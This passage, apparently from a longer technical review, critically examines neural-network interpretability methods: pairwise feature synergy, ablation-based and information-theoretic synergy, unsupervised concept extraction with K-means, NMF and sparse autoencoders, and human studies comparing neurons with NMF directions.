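To support the second premise, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues cite a theorem about networks trained to classify. If training finds the best possible solution and the inputs arise in a particular way, the activations that feed the final classifier are a linear function of the underlying features. The theorem doesn't cover the early layers, where the interpretability index works best. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that it also assumes as many neurons as features, which rules out the kind of superposition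 that makes unmixing necessary.

Results from compressed sensing partly fill that gap. They show that N features can be recovered from M neurons if at most K features are present at once and M is larger than some constant times K log(N/K). For 10,000 features with 10 present at a time, K log(N/K) is about 69, so a few hundred neurons could be enough, depending on the constant.

Even if both premises hold, they imply only that true features score highest. A search for combinations also needs higher-scoring mixtures to be closer to a true feature, which the premises don't guarantee. For example, a mixture of cats and dogs might score 0.9 and a mixture of cats and cars 0.5, though each contains two features in equal parts. Replacing the second mixture with the first would raise the score without getting closer to a true feature. So a pair of neurons that scores higher than either neuron alone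 may still be a mixture, but of more similar features.

The first premise is the most doubtful, because a conjunction of two features can have a higher index than either feature alone. Suppose one feature is "red" and another is "on water", each equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise. The top images for "red" might include cars, birds and trucks, and those for "on water" might include boats, ducks and frogs. The sum of the two features reaches 2 only when both are present, so its top five images could all be red boats. With class labels as the similarity measure, the sum would then get the highest possible index, and each of the true features would get a lower one. If two neurons represented these features perfectly, the index would show synergy between them, although neither neuron was polysemantic.

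If every sum that scores well counts as a feature, no result could contradict the premise, so calling "red boat" a feature too is a weak defense. A more promising defense is to score the direction over its whole range. At a value of 1, the sum responds to red cars and to ducks on a pond, which shows that it is mixed. This saves the premise in the example, but it requires giving up an index that uses five images.

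At least in images, a feature can score as interpretable even if people have no word for it. A participant can match a texture without naming it, and LPIPS doesn't use names. The lack of a word affects scores based on written descriptions more, because a description that fails to capture the feature will predict it badly.

The more serious difficulty is with features that people can't see in the examples. Klindt and colleagues' 2023 paper defines a feature by whether people can discern it. This makes the first premise close to true by definition, but limits the argument to features that people recognise. Language models use at least some that are hard to recognise. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond at particular character positions in a line of text and together let the model predict where the line will break. They found similar features in Gemma 3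 4B, and seven of the eight clearest closely followed a single neuron.

A neuron that tracks the number of characters since the last line break may activate on passages that share no topic or words. A judge who reads short excerpts from them without that count would probably call the neuron uninterpretable. A search that maximised this judge's score would skip the neuron, or combine it with others until a visible topic dominated the examples.

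## Feature synergy between pairs of neurons

The smallest combination has two neurons. Klindt and colleagues score it by how much clearer it is than the better of the two:

Synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

The interpretability index (II) is the average similarity among a direction's top images. Positive synergy means that the top images of the sum are more alike than those of either neuron alone. Before adding two neurons' activity, Klindt and colleagues *z-score* it by subtracting each neuron's mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. Only the division affects how the images rank, because subtracting the mean changes the sum by the same amount for every image.

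### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has six images, and the index uses the top two instead of the top five. Two images have a similarity of 1 if they show the same class and 0 otherwise. With the formula as Klindt and colleagues print it, the index is 2 if the top two images show the same class and 1 if they show different classes.

| Image | a | b | a + b | c | d | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
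| Cat 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Car 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Horse 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Horse 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Neuron a's top two images are a car and a cat, and neuron b's are a horse and a cat, so each neuron has an index of 1. Only the cats activate both neurons, so the sum ranks both cats first and has an index of 2. The synergy is 2 − 1 = +1. (Z-scoring makes no difference here, because a and b take the same six values in a different order.)

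Neuron c responds only to cars and neuron d only to horses, so each has an index of 2. The top two images of c + d are a car and a horse, which gives an index of 1 and a synergy of −1. Adding two clear neurons has produced a mixed response like that of a polysemantic neuron.

The pair a and c shows why the formula subtracts the maximum of the two separate scores instead of their average. Both neurons respond to cars, so the sum has two cars at the top and an index of 2, but it is no clearer than c alone. Subtracting the maximum gives a synergy of 0, while subtracting the average of 1.5 would give +0.5. With the average, a very clear neuron could appear to have synergy with almost any partner too weak to make the sum less clear.

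### All the pairs in one layer

Klindt and colleagues computed the synergy of all 32,640 pairs of neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. As they expected, most pairs had negative synergy. They describe the minority with positive synergy as "a good fraction" but don't give a count. For the two pairs with the highest synergy, they show the top four images for each neuron and for the sum, and they judge the sum's images more interpretable.

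The share of positive pairs is weak evidence by itself. Suppose the index of the sum of two neurons were a random draw from the distribution of individual neurons' scores. The sum would then score higher than both neurons one time in three, because each of the three scores would be equally likely to be the highest. About a third of pairs would therefore be positive even if there were nothing special about any of them.

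Correlated neurons had slightly higher synergy, but this could also come from the formula. If two neurons are perfectly correlated, their z-scored activities are identical, so their sum ranks images exactly as each neuron does and the synergy is 0. Most pairs score below 0, so near-duplicates score above average even though their sum is no clearer than either neuron. Klindt and colleagues put more weight on the fact that some uncorrelated neurons had a very interpretable sum, which means correlation alone can't identify the interpretable pairs.

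They also compared each neuron's own index with the highest synergy it reached with any partner, and found a strong negative relationship. They argue that a clear neuron already represents one thing, so any partner dilutes it. This happens to neurons c and d in the table. But the formula would produce a negative relationship even without dilution, because a pair's synergy can never exceed II(a + b) − II(a), which subtracts more when neuron a is clearer. To see how much of the relationship comes from this subtraction, researchers could shuffle the values of II(a + b) among the pairs and recompute the synergies. The results would support dilution only if the relationship were steeper in the real data than in the shuffled data.

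Another experiment by Klindt and colleagues supports dilution without relying on this subtraction. They took pairs of directions found by a clustering algorithm, choosing clusters far apart in activation space. They moved in steps from one direction to the other and scored the images closest to each point along the way. The index was high at both ends and dropped strongly in between, so blends of two clear directions were less clear than the originals, at least when those directions were very different.

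### Neurons that are active alone

Klindt and colleagues found that neurons active together with the rest of the layer are less clear. They measured this joint activity by correlating each neuron's response with the average response of the others. To explain the finding, they suggest that ReLU leaves some inputs for a single neuron to represent alone.

This explanation is hard to apply to a wide layer. Before ReLU, each of K neurons is either positive or negative, so there are 2ᴷ possible sign patterns, of which K leave exactly one neuron active. That is half of all patterns for two neurons, but only 256 out of about 10⁷⁷ for 256 neurons. Unless those few patterns are heavily overrepresented in the data, almost no image will activate one neuron alone. A weaker version of the idea may still hold, in which a neuron is clearer when fewer other neurons are active with it. This is closer to what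 the correlation measures.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve ReLU, is that many neurons in an early layer respond partly to the overall contrast of an image. If a neuron responded mostly to contrast, its activation would rise and fall with the rest of the layer. Its top images would be high-contrast pictures of unrelated things, which would give it a low index. Comparing neurons on images with matched contrast would test this.

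If a shared signal does blur these neurons, adding them strengthens that signal. Subtracting one from the other can remove it, as in the earlier example of cats and brightness, but the pairwise search does not include a − b.

### Only one pair of weights

After z-scoring, Klindt and colleagues give both neurons in a pair a weight of 1, so they don't test directions that subtract one neuron from the other or weight the two unequally. A pair that shows no synergy may therefore still have a clear direction.

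Equal weights after z-scoring also don't guarantee that both neurons influence the top images equally. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on one image in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.03, so its z-score on those rare images is about 32. A neuron with an activation of 1 on half the images and 0 on the rest has a z-score of only 1 on the images that activate it. When the two z-scores are added, the images that activate the rare neuron rank first, and the common neuron can only change their order.

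A scan over weights would address both problems. For each pair, researchers could score the directions cos θ · a + sin θ · b, moving θ around the full circle in steps of 15 degrees. This gives 24 directions per pair, including the single neurons and their negatives. The scan would also show how sensitive a good result is to the exact weights. If the index peaked at the same angle in two separate sets of images, the peak would be unlikely to be due to chance.

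### The best of many pairs

Trying more weights would increase the role of luck in the search. An index based on five images is noisy, so the highest of 32,640 scores is already likely to be partly luck. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so five images drawn at random have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of all belonging to the same class. Among 32,640 random sets of five, about three would get a perfect score based on class labels.

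This model only approximates the experiment. Klindt and colleagues mainly use perceptual similarity instead of class labels, a neuron's top images are not a random sample, and pairs that share a neuron are not independent. But it shows that a few excellent scores out of so many are not surprising. The same problem affects their comparison of single neurons, since each neuron's maximum synergy is the highest of 255 noisy values.

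Klindt and colleagues report no test of their top pairs on new images. A simple test would split the dataset in half, choose the pairs with the highest synergy on one half, and recompute their synergy on the other. The scores would almost certainly fall, because selecting the highest scores favours pairs that scored well partly by chance. If the scores stayed clearly above zero, the gain measured by this index would be real.

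In the clustering part of their study, Klindt and colleagues found that activation clusters were more interpretable than single neurons even in an untrained network. Some of the gain from combining neurons may therefore come from the images and the network's design, so a held-out test would not show that training produced the synergy. Repeating the pairwise search in an untrained copy of the network would show how much synergy was there before training, but Klindt and colleagues don't report this check for pairs.

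A human study would also help, because the index agrees only moderately with human judgement and that comparison used single neurons. Testing 50 top pairs and their member neurons would involve at most 150 directions. At 30 answers per direction, the study would need up to 4,500 answers and cost about $310, at $2.75 per 40 trials. The pairs should be chosen using images not shown in the study, since otherwise participants would see the same top images that produced the high scores by chance.

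### A hidden feature or a conjunction?

Even if a pair passes all these tests, its sum may only represent a conjunction of two features, rather than a single feature that was hidden in two polysemantic neurons. For example, if neuron a represents "red" and neuron b represents "on water", red boats can produce the highest sum.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in their classifiers for text. A classifier that uses one neuron may detect living female soccer players poorly, while one that uses three detects them well. The improvement could be due to superposition, but it could also occur because the model has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for people who play soccer. In that case, the three-neuron classifier detects the intersection of three features that individual neurons already represent.

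Gurnee and colleagues point out that a concept can also be a union of several features, so a classifier would again need several neurons to detect it. Unions are less of a problem for feature synergy. Adding a car neuron to a horse neuron gives a detector for "car or horse", but its top images are less alike than before, so its synergy is negative. Intersections are the main source of confusion because they make the top images more alike.

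Images that activate only one of the neurons can help to distinguish a conjunction from a hidden feature. In the worked example, the images that activate a but not b are cars, which have nothing in common with the cats that activate the sum most. In the "red" and "on water" example, the images that activate a but not b are red objects on land, which are the same color as the red boats. If each neuron's separate images have a common property that the sum's top images also have, the sum is probably a conjunction. Otherwise, a hidden feature is more likely.

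The hidden-feature explanation also predicts that a polysemantic neuron is active alongside different neurons for each of its meanings. Neuron a responds to both cats and cars, but neuron b is active only for the cats among these, so b's activity shows which of a's two meanings applies. Shabalin and Piotrowski propose that in language models, a small set of co-active neurons similarly identifies each cluster of a polysemantic neuron's activations. If so, sparse combinations of neurons could represent the common, interpretable features that a feed-forward layer uses. As of October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski still present this as a hypothesis.

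### Synergy in information theory

Information theory has an older concept of synergy, which concerns how much information two variables together provide about a third. It is based on the *mutual information* I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y.

The standard example of synergy is XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the inputs are independent coin flips, either one alone carries 0 bits of information about the output, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. The two inputs together determine the output, so they carry 1 bit.

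Williams and Beer proposed splitting such information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts in 2010. The number of terms grows so quickly that the full calculation is impractical for more than a few inputs. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, use a simpler formula for N inputs:

Syn(X → Y) = I(X; Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ; Y) + I(Xᵢ; Y)]

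X is the full set of inputs, Xᵢ is one of them, and X₋ᵢ is all the others. For two inputs, the formula reduces to the joint information minus the information from each input separately. XOR scores 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. Two identical inputs that each determine a one-bit output score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In Williams and Beer's terms, the two-input score is synergy minus redundancy, so a score of 0 can mean that both are present in equal amounts.

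A search for feature synergy would miss XOR, because no weighted sum of the two inputs ranks all the cases with an output of 1 above all the others. The sum X₁ + X₂ is highest when both inputs are 1, but the output is then 0. The difference X₁ − X₂ is highest when only X₁ is 1, which covers half of the cases where the output is 1.

Feature synergy and information-theoretic synergy can have opposite signs. In the worked example, neuron a's exact activation is enough to tell whether an image shows a cat, because only cats have values of 0.8 or 0.9. The same is true of neuron b. With six equally likely images, "cat or not" carries 0.92 bits, so the information-theoretic score is 0.92 − 0.92 − 0.92 = −0.92. The pair is completely redundant by this measure, but its feature synergy is +1. If we record only whether each neuron is active, neither neuron alone is enough to identify cats, and the information-theoretic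 score becomes +0.42.

The difference arises because mutual information counts anything that could be decoded from a neuron's activity, however complicated the decoding, while feature synergy depends only on which images produce the highest activations. Feature synergy also needs no target variable, whereas information-theoretic synergy is always defined relative to one, such as a label.

Westphal and colleagues argue that functions with more information-theoretic synergy generalise better. In residual networks of different depths trained on CIFAR-10, they found a correlation of −0.79 between a related measure of synergy and the gap between training and test performance. This measure concerned how image content interacted with random cropping and flipping during training, so the result doesn't show that networks with more synergistic pairs of neurons, in Klindt and colleagues' sense, generalise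 better.

### Synergy under ablation

Another approach is to ablate, or remove, neurons and see how the output changes. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) did this in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They fine-tuned these language models to score how well a passage matches a search query, using LoRA, which adds small trainable updates to existing weights. They then ablated a neuron by resetting its weights to their values before fine-tuning.

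Let ℓ(x) be the score for input x, and let ℓ₋ᵢ(x) be the score after ablating neuron i. Their evaluation formula for the synergy of neurons i and j is the average over inputs of

ℓ(x) − ℓ₋ᵢ(x) − ℓ₋ⱼ(x) + ℓ₋ᵢⱼ(x)

Three invented pairs show what its sign means.

| Pair | Both intact | Without i | Without j | Without both | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
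| Contribute separately | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interchangeable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Neurons that work only together have positive synergy, and interchangeable ones have negative synergy. This fits one of the paper's descriptions of positive synergy, in which neurons "cooperate to produce information neither could alone". But Chowdhury and colleagues also say a positive value means that removing both neurons has a larger effect than the sum of the two separate removals, which is backwards. When two neurons work only together, each separate removal has an effect of 1 point, for a total of 2, while removing both has an effect of only 1. The joint removal has the larger effect when the neurons are interchangeable, because either one is enough without the other.

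The 2025 preprint's formulas are also inconsistent, because the one for finding groups of neurons starts with a minus sign and the one for evaluating them doesn't. If both are taken literally, the search would favour interchangeable neurons and the evaluation would then penalise them. In the conference version, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026) removed the minus sign but kept the reversed description. The main results for language models are identical in both versions, so the minus sign may have been a misprint.

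Averaging over inputs can also hide cooperation. Suppose two neurons jointly raise the score of relevant passages by 1 and lower the score of irrelevant ones by 1, and neither has any effect alone. Their synergy is +1 on relevant passages and −1 on irrelevant ones, so with equal numbers of each, the average is 0. Averaging the absolute values would reveal such a pair but would no longer distinguish cooperation from redundancy.

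The definition of the score itself creates a more serious problem. Chowdhury and colleagues compute it by applying the model's final scoring weights directly to the output of the layer they are studying, which makes it a linear function of that output. The output is a sum with one term per neuron. So if ablating neuron i lowers the score by tᵢ, and ablating neuron j lowers it by tⱼ, ablating both lowers it by tᵢ + tⱼ. The formula then gives

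ℓ − (ℓ − tᵢ) − (ℓ − tⱼ) + (ℓ − tᵢ − tⱼ) = 0

for every pair in the layer. Since the reported synergies are not zero, the actual calculation must have included something that the definition leaves out, such as a normalisation step before the scoring weights. The reported values could then partly reflect the effect of neurons on that normalisation.

The same algebra shows that ablation synergy differs from feature synergy. If a later part of the network takes the sum a + b as input, each neuron contributes additively to that input, so ablation synergy at that point is zero, however interpretable the sum is.

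To find larger groups, Chowdhury and colleagues used an algorithm from the theory of hedonic games, which studies how participants form groups when each ranks the groups it could join. The algorithm samples 800,000 candidate groups of two to ten neurons, estimates each neuron's best partners, and forms groups that contain every member's best partners. On the passage-ranking task, the average synergy between neurons in the same group was 0.11 to 0.14, depending on the model. It was near zero for random groups and negative for groups of neurons with similar activity. The algorithm selected for synergy, so this comparison mostly confirms that the selection worked.

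The effect on ranking quality is better evidence, because the search didn't optimise it directly. Ablating one group lowered NDCG@10, which measures ranking quality from 0 to 1, by 0.14 to 0.17 on separate test queries. For groups based on similar activity, the loss was 0.03 to 0.04. The groups are large, however. Chowdhury and colleagues report about 500 groups of two or more neurons, covering about 14,000 neurons, an average of 28 per group. The largest group in each layer had more than 150.

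Results from the other tasks are harder to trust. In one, the models had to predict the fraction of query words that appear in a passage. Always answering 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25, but the fine-tuned Mistral model had an error of 10.94. Its groups of neurons still scored about as well as those in the other models on synergy and on how closely their activity followed known properties of the text. If the model hadn't learned the task, it is unclear what those groups had learned to do.

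The 2026 version adds an experiment that comes closer to feature synergy. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and grouped the 256 neurons in each hidden layer by ablation synergy. For each group, they averaged the neurons' activity, took the 128 images with the highest average, and measured *purity*, the share of those images that showed the most common digit. Mean purity was 0.86 for the synergistic groups, 0.52 for the best alternative that grouped neurons by similar activity, and 0.18 for random groups. In one layer, mean purity was 0.88 in the trained network and 0.20 in an untrained one.

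These groups contained about eight neurons on average, and the study included an untrained control, which the CIFAR-10 search lacks. But Chowdhury and colleagues compare groups only with other groups, not with the individual neurons in them. A group could reach high purity because one of its neurons already responds only to sevens. Subtracting the purity of each group's purest neuron from that of the group, as Klindt and colleagues do with their index, would show whether combining the neurons added anything.

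## Directions found without labels in image networks

Adding two neurons with equal weights produces very few of the possible directions in a layer. Klindt and colleagues also ran a wider search on the same 256 neurons in the early layer of ResNet50. They used standard algorithms to find directions without class labels, allowing any weights on any number of neurons.

Klindt and colleagues first run CIFAR-10 images through the network, which turns each image into a list of 256 channel averages. They then use an algorithm to look for structure in these lists and produce a set of directions. Finally, they score each direction with the interpretability index.

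### Five methods and their assumptions

The algorithms were principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), K-means clustering and a sparse autoencoder. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that all of these except ICA, which they don't cover, are versions of one problem. Put the activations in a matrix A with one row per image, and look for

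A ≈ UVᵀ

where each column of V is a direction and each row of U lists how much of every direction one image contains. The methods all minimise the squared error of this approximation, but they put different restrictions on U and V. Each restriction is an assumption about the data. The last column of the table applies the methods to the earlier layer with two neurons, where a cat gives the activations (3, 3), a car (3, 0) and a horse (0, 3).

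| Method | Assumption | Directions found in the example |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The important directions are those along which the data vary most, and they are at right angles | A − B, then A + B |
| ICA | The data are a mixture of features that vary independently | None |
| NMF, two directions | Features add up and never cancel | A and B |
| K-means, three clusters | Each image belongs to exactly one group | A + B, A and B |
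| Sparse autoencoder, three hidden units | Each image uses only a few directions | A + B, A and B |

NMF returns the two neurons, because it can rebuild a cat exactly as a car plus a horse. The sparse autoencoder has a lower sparsity penalty with a separate direction for cats. If all its directions have length 1, the penalty for a cat is 3√2 ≈ 4.24 with its own direction and 6 as a car plus a horse. ICA finds nothing, because two independent quantities that each take at least two values would produce at least four different images, and there are only three.

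ICA also needs features that don't follow a normal distribution. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat methods like these as guesses about how hidden concepts generate the activations. In one of their examples, the concepts are independent and normally distributed, and a matrix G turns them into activations. The activations are then normally distributed with covariance GGᵀ. If we first rotate the concepts by any rotation O, the covariance is still (GO)(GO)ᵀ = GOOᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ. No method could find the original directions, however much data it had, because G and GO produce the same distribution of activations.

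K-means starts with K centres. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Klindt and colleagues used a version that measures nearness by the angle between activation vectors. The final K centres serve as the directions.

### K-means scores best

The K-means directions had a mean index of −0.0159, higher than every other method. The best sparse autoencoder scored −0.0188, still better than individual neurons. The index is proportional to the average distance between a direction's top images, with the sign reversed, so the top images of a K-means direction were on average about 15 per cent closer together than those of an autoencoder direction. Klindt and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice a difference of this size.

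They gave the autoencoder a reasonable chance, training it for 200 epochs on the activations of all 50,000 training images and trying several hidden sizes and sparsity penalties. But it was a simple early design, and Squires and Ravikumar point out that training the same autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed can produce very different concepts.

Scores were about the same with 128, 256 and 512 clusters, so the advantage doesn't depend on having more directions than neurons, which superposition would require.

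Klindt and colleagues also split the neurons into the 128 with the highest index and the 128 with the lowest, and ran K-means on each half. The two sets of directions scored equally well, so the less interpretable neurons together carry enough information to sort images into coherent groups. This fits the idea that clear features are hidden in mixed neurons, though almost any 128 measurements of an image might be enough to find similar ones.

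The simulated participant also predicted the responses of clusters better than those of neurons. This held for all three similarity measures, even when the query images caused less extreme activations. The gain was largest for average colour and smallest for class labels.

### Does the index favour clusters?

K-means has a built-in advantage on this index. It groups images with similar activation vectors in one image network, and LPIPS rates two images as similar when their activations are close in another network. K-means therefore comes close to optimising the score directly, whereas PCA maximises variance and an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active units.

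K-means' assumption that each input belongs to one group is also a poor match for superposition, in which several features can be present at once. A red boat on water would have to go into one group, so K-means would need a separate cluster for every common combination of features. Fel and colleagues similarly criticize its limited expressiveness. They applied K-means, NMF and PCA to the second-to-last layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. In ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.66 for K-means, 0.57 for NMF and 0.54 for PCA. However, K-means was the most stable and returned nearly the same directions from different subsets of the images, while PCA's directions changed considerably.

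Another complication is how to measure a cluster's response. In the example, the centre of the car cluster is (3, 0), which points along neuron A. Its dot product with a cat is 9, the same as with a car, so as a weighted sum it is exactly as mixed as neuron A. But the car is at distance 0 from the centre and the cat is at distance 3. Ranking images by distance makes the same direction a perfect car detector. The algebra shows where the difference comes from:

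‖f(x) − v‖² = ‖f(x)‖² − 2 f(x) · v + ‖v‖²

Distance subtracts credit for activity that the centre doesn't predict, such as the cat's activation of neuron B.

Klindt and colleagues define a direction's response as a dot product, but they use distance in their interpolation test and in their analysis of how responses spread over the images. Scoring both neurons and centres by dot product and by distance would separate the benefit of a better direction from the benefit of a stricter measure.

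In the earlier interpolation test, the index fell between two distant cluster centres, μₐ and μ_b, at the blends αμₐ + (1 − α)μ_b, each rescaled to length 1. The index did not have to fall, because a blend of two features can itself be a feature. In the example, the cat direction is halfway between the car and horse directions. But there may be few images between two distant clusters, in which case the images nearest a blend would come from different groups.

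Klindt and colleagues also measured how much a direction's response changes when the image changes slightly. Responses along clearer directions changed a little less, but the correlation was only −0.18, so clarity accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation.

### Cluster centres use many neurons

None of this shows that *sparse* combinations are clearer than neurons. A cluster centre is an average of activation vectors, and after ReLU no activation is negative, so a neuron has a weight of exactly zero only if it is inactive for every image in the cluster. Each activation is itself an average over all positions in an image, so the neuron must also be inactive at every position. With 50,000 images in 256 clusters, the average cluster has about 195 images. Even a neuron that is active on only 5 per cent of images, independently of the clusters, would be inactive for all 195 only about once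 in 22,000 cases.

Most of the weights in each K-means centre could be tiny, so a few neurons might still determine nearly all of its direction. Researchers could check this by keeping only the two, four or sixteen largest weights of each centre and recomputing the index. Klindt and colleagues don't report such a test. Their K-means result supports directions that are not aligned with individual neurons, and their evidence for small combinations comes from a separate search over pairs of neurons.

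### The same gap before training

Clusters were more interpretable than neurons even in an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Klindt and colleagues took the idea for this control from work on language models, which had also found interpretable directions in untrained models.

A network with random weights still tends to give similar activations to similar images, so a group of nearby activation vectors tends to correspond to images that look alike. A single random neuron measures only one property of the image, and very different images can have high values of that property. Clusters would therefore be easier to interpret than neurons even in a network that had learned nothing.

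Average colour was a good guide to the responses of both neurons and clusters in the untrained network, but class labels became a better guide after training. This is evidence that training gave the layer information about categories. Because the change occurred in individual neurons as well as clusters, it doesn't show that training stored features in combinations of neurons.

The claim that the directions are learned could still be partly right. If training widened the gap between clusters and neurons for class labels, that would suggest the network had learned features that single neurons don't show. Klindt and colleagues describe the shift from colour to labels but don't report testing whether the gap grew. Clustering the images by their raw pixels would be another useful test. If those clusters scored as well as clusters of activations, the index would mainly be detecting similarities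 already present in the images.

### CRAFT and non-negative directions

Colin and colleagues ran a human study, which avoids the overlap between K-means and the index. They compared neurons with directions from CRAFT, an NMF-based method that Fel, Picard and colleagues developed to explain image classifiers (*CRAFT*, 2022). Several researchers worked on both the study and CRAFT.

CRAFT starts with the images that a network assigns to one class, whether or not the network is right. It cuts them into crops, resizes the crops, and runs them through the network. In a convolutional network, it averages the activations over all positions. It then solves

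minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W

where each column of W is a direction and U holds the amounts. To see what a direction represents, a person looks at the crops with the largest amounts of it.

NMF encourages sparsity because it doesn't allow negative numbers. If a direction puts weight on a neuron that is inactive for some crop, using the direction adds activity to that neuron's reconstruction that no other direction can cancel. The easiest way to avoid this error is to leave the neuron out of the direction. In Hoyer's experiments with faces and natural scenes, this tendency varied with the data, so NMF doesn't guarantee directions with few neurons.

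If a direction is still hard to understand, CRAFT can split it. It takes the 10 per cent of crops in which the direction is strongest and repeats the factorisation on them at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues argue that later layers of a classifier merge different patterns from the same class, so an earlier layer may still represent them separately.

The amounts in U are fitted together for each image, rather than computed as a separate dot product for each direction. Suppose a dictionary for the example layer contains A + B and A, and the images are only cats and cars. The best fit for a cat is 3 units of A + B and none of A, while the best fit for a car is 3 units of A. Neuron A responds equally to cats and cars when read alone, but its direction in this dictionary is used only for cars. Any advantage of CRAFT's directions over neurons may therefore come partly from fitting the amounts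 together.

### The human comparison

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people for three experiments. In the matching task, one group saw only neurons and another saw only NMF directions.

For ResNet50, they began with 80 neurons from the study by Zimmermann and colleagues. They replaced those in convolutional layers with the matching channels one step later, before a ReLU removes negative values. For VGG16, they chose 80 neurons at random. The neurons came from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 layers of VGG16, both trained on ImageNet. Each neuron had ten versions of its trial, with nine strongly activating reference images drawn from its top 150.

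Of the 481 participants, 392 passed the checks for attention, practice and timing. The total of 16,835 responses is exactly 35 for each person recruited, so it probably includes responses from those who failed. The analysed sample of 392 people would have given 13,720 responses.

The first experiment used the standard task. The second added the control that keeps participants from relying on category differences. Colin and colleagues searched the 400 least activating images for examples with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones. If there were too few, they moved up to broader categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. This worked for all but one unit, which they removed from both conditions. The third experiment used the same control with VGG16.

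| Experiment | Network | Category control | Neurons | NMF directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for each accuracy is about ±1.5 points, and all three differences are statistically significant. In the second experiment, participants made 37 per cent fewer errors with NMF directions than with neurons. The difference nearly doubled under the control for the category shortcut, which should have reduced it if the advantage had come from that shortcut.

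Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the control didn't remove every shortcut. A later study from the same group, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people can do by elimination. For neurons in ResNet50, it replaced the strong reference images with images from the middle of each neuron's range, which carry almost no information about what the neuron detects. Participants were still right in 60.0 per cent of trials.

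That baseline could be higher for NMF directions than for neurons, but it would have to be much higher to explain the result. Suppose participants either understand a unit and answer correctly, or answer by elimination and are right 60 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 76.2 per cent for neurons then means that they understand about 40 per cent of them. If they also understood only 40 per cent of the NMF directions, they would have to be right 75 per cent of the time when answering by elimination to reach 85.1 per cent.

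### How the directions were matched to neurons

The choice of directions matters as much as the task. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues learned a separate dictionary of ten directions and tested only the one active most often. They didn't pick one at random because some of the ten might represent only noise. They also didn't pick by importance to the network's output, since they hadn't chosen the neurons that way.

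This rule is fair in that it doesn't select directions for being clear. The chosen directions also affected each network's output about as much as the neurons did on a gradient-based measure, with no significant difference in ResNet50 and a slightly larger effect for the directions in VGG16.

But 85.1 per cent is the accuracy for the most common direction out of ten. If a neuron responds mostly to cats and sometimes to cars, the test may include the cat direction and leave out the car direction, along with any that represent noise. Someone who uses a dictionary to understand a layer has to read every direction in the dictionary, and the average one may be much less clear than the one in the test.

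The comparison also provides little evidence about feature synergy, which requires a combination to be clearer than its clearest member. Colin and colleagues compared each direction with the neuron used to find it. Other neurons may also contribute to the direction, and one of them may be clearer. They didn't test those neurons, so some of the directions might be no easier to understand than their clearest neuron.

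The directions combine many neurons. Their average Hoyer score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, an equally weighted sum of 100 neurons scores 0.40, and one of 86 neurons scores 0.45. The actual weights are uneven, so a few neurons may dominate, but participants judged the full directions, not versions with fewer neurons.

### Depth and differences between networks

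NMF directions were clearer in later layers. The correlation between depth and accuracy was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionaries grows with depth.

The averages suggest that the advantage of directions over neurons grows with depth, but a significant correlation in one condition and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the two correlations differ. In VGG16, the correlations of 0.38 and 0.24 are close enough that chance could explain the gap. A better test would subtract each neuron's accuracy from that of its matched direction and correlate the difference with depth. If the pattern holds, human evidence for combinations is strongest in later layers, whereas Klindt and colleagues found their advantage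 in an early layer, where their index agreed best with human judgments.

Colin and colleagues also used the Hoyer scores to compare the two networks. ResNet50's lower score means its directions are spread over more neurons, which they interpret as more superposition. They argue that this hides how interpretable the network is. People did about equally well with neurons from both networks, but better with ResNet50's NMF directions than with VGG16's (85.1 per cent against 81.5). The reported p-value of 0.016 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

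The difference in Hoyer scores is hard to interpret because the score depends on layer width. An equally weighted sum of 100 neurons scores 0.40 in a layer of 256 neurons and 0.58 in a layer of 512, a much larger difference than the 0.05 between the networks. A fair comparison would match layers by width, though even then a spread-out direction wouldn't imply superposition.

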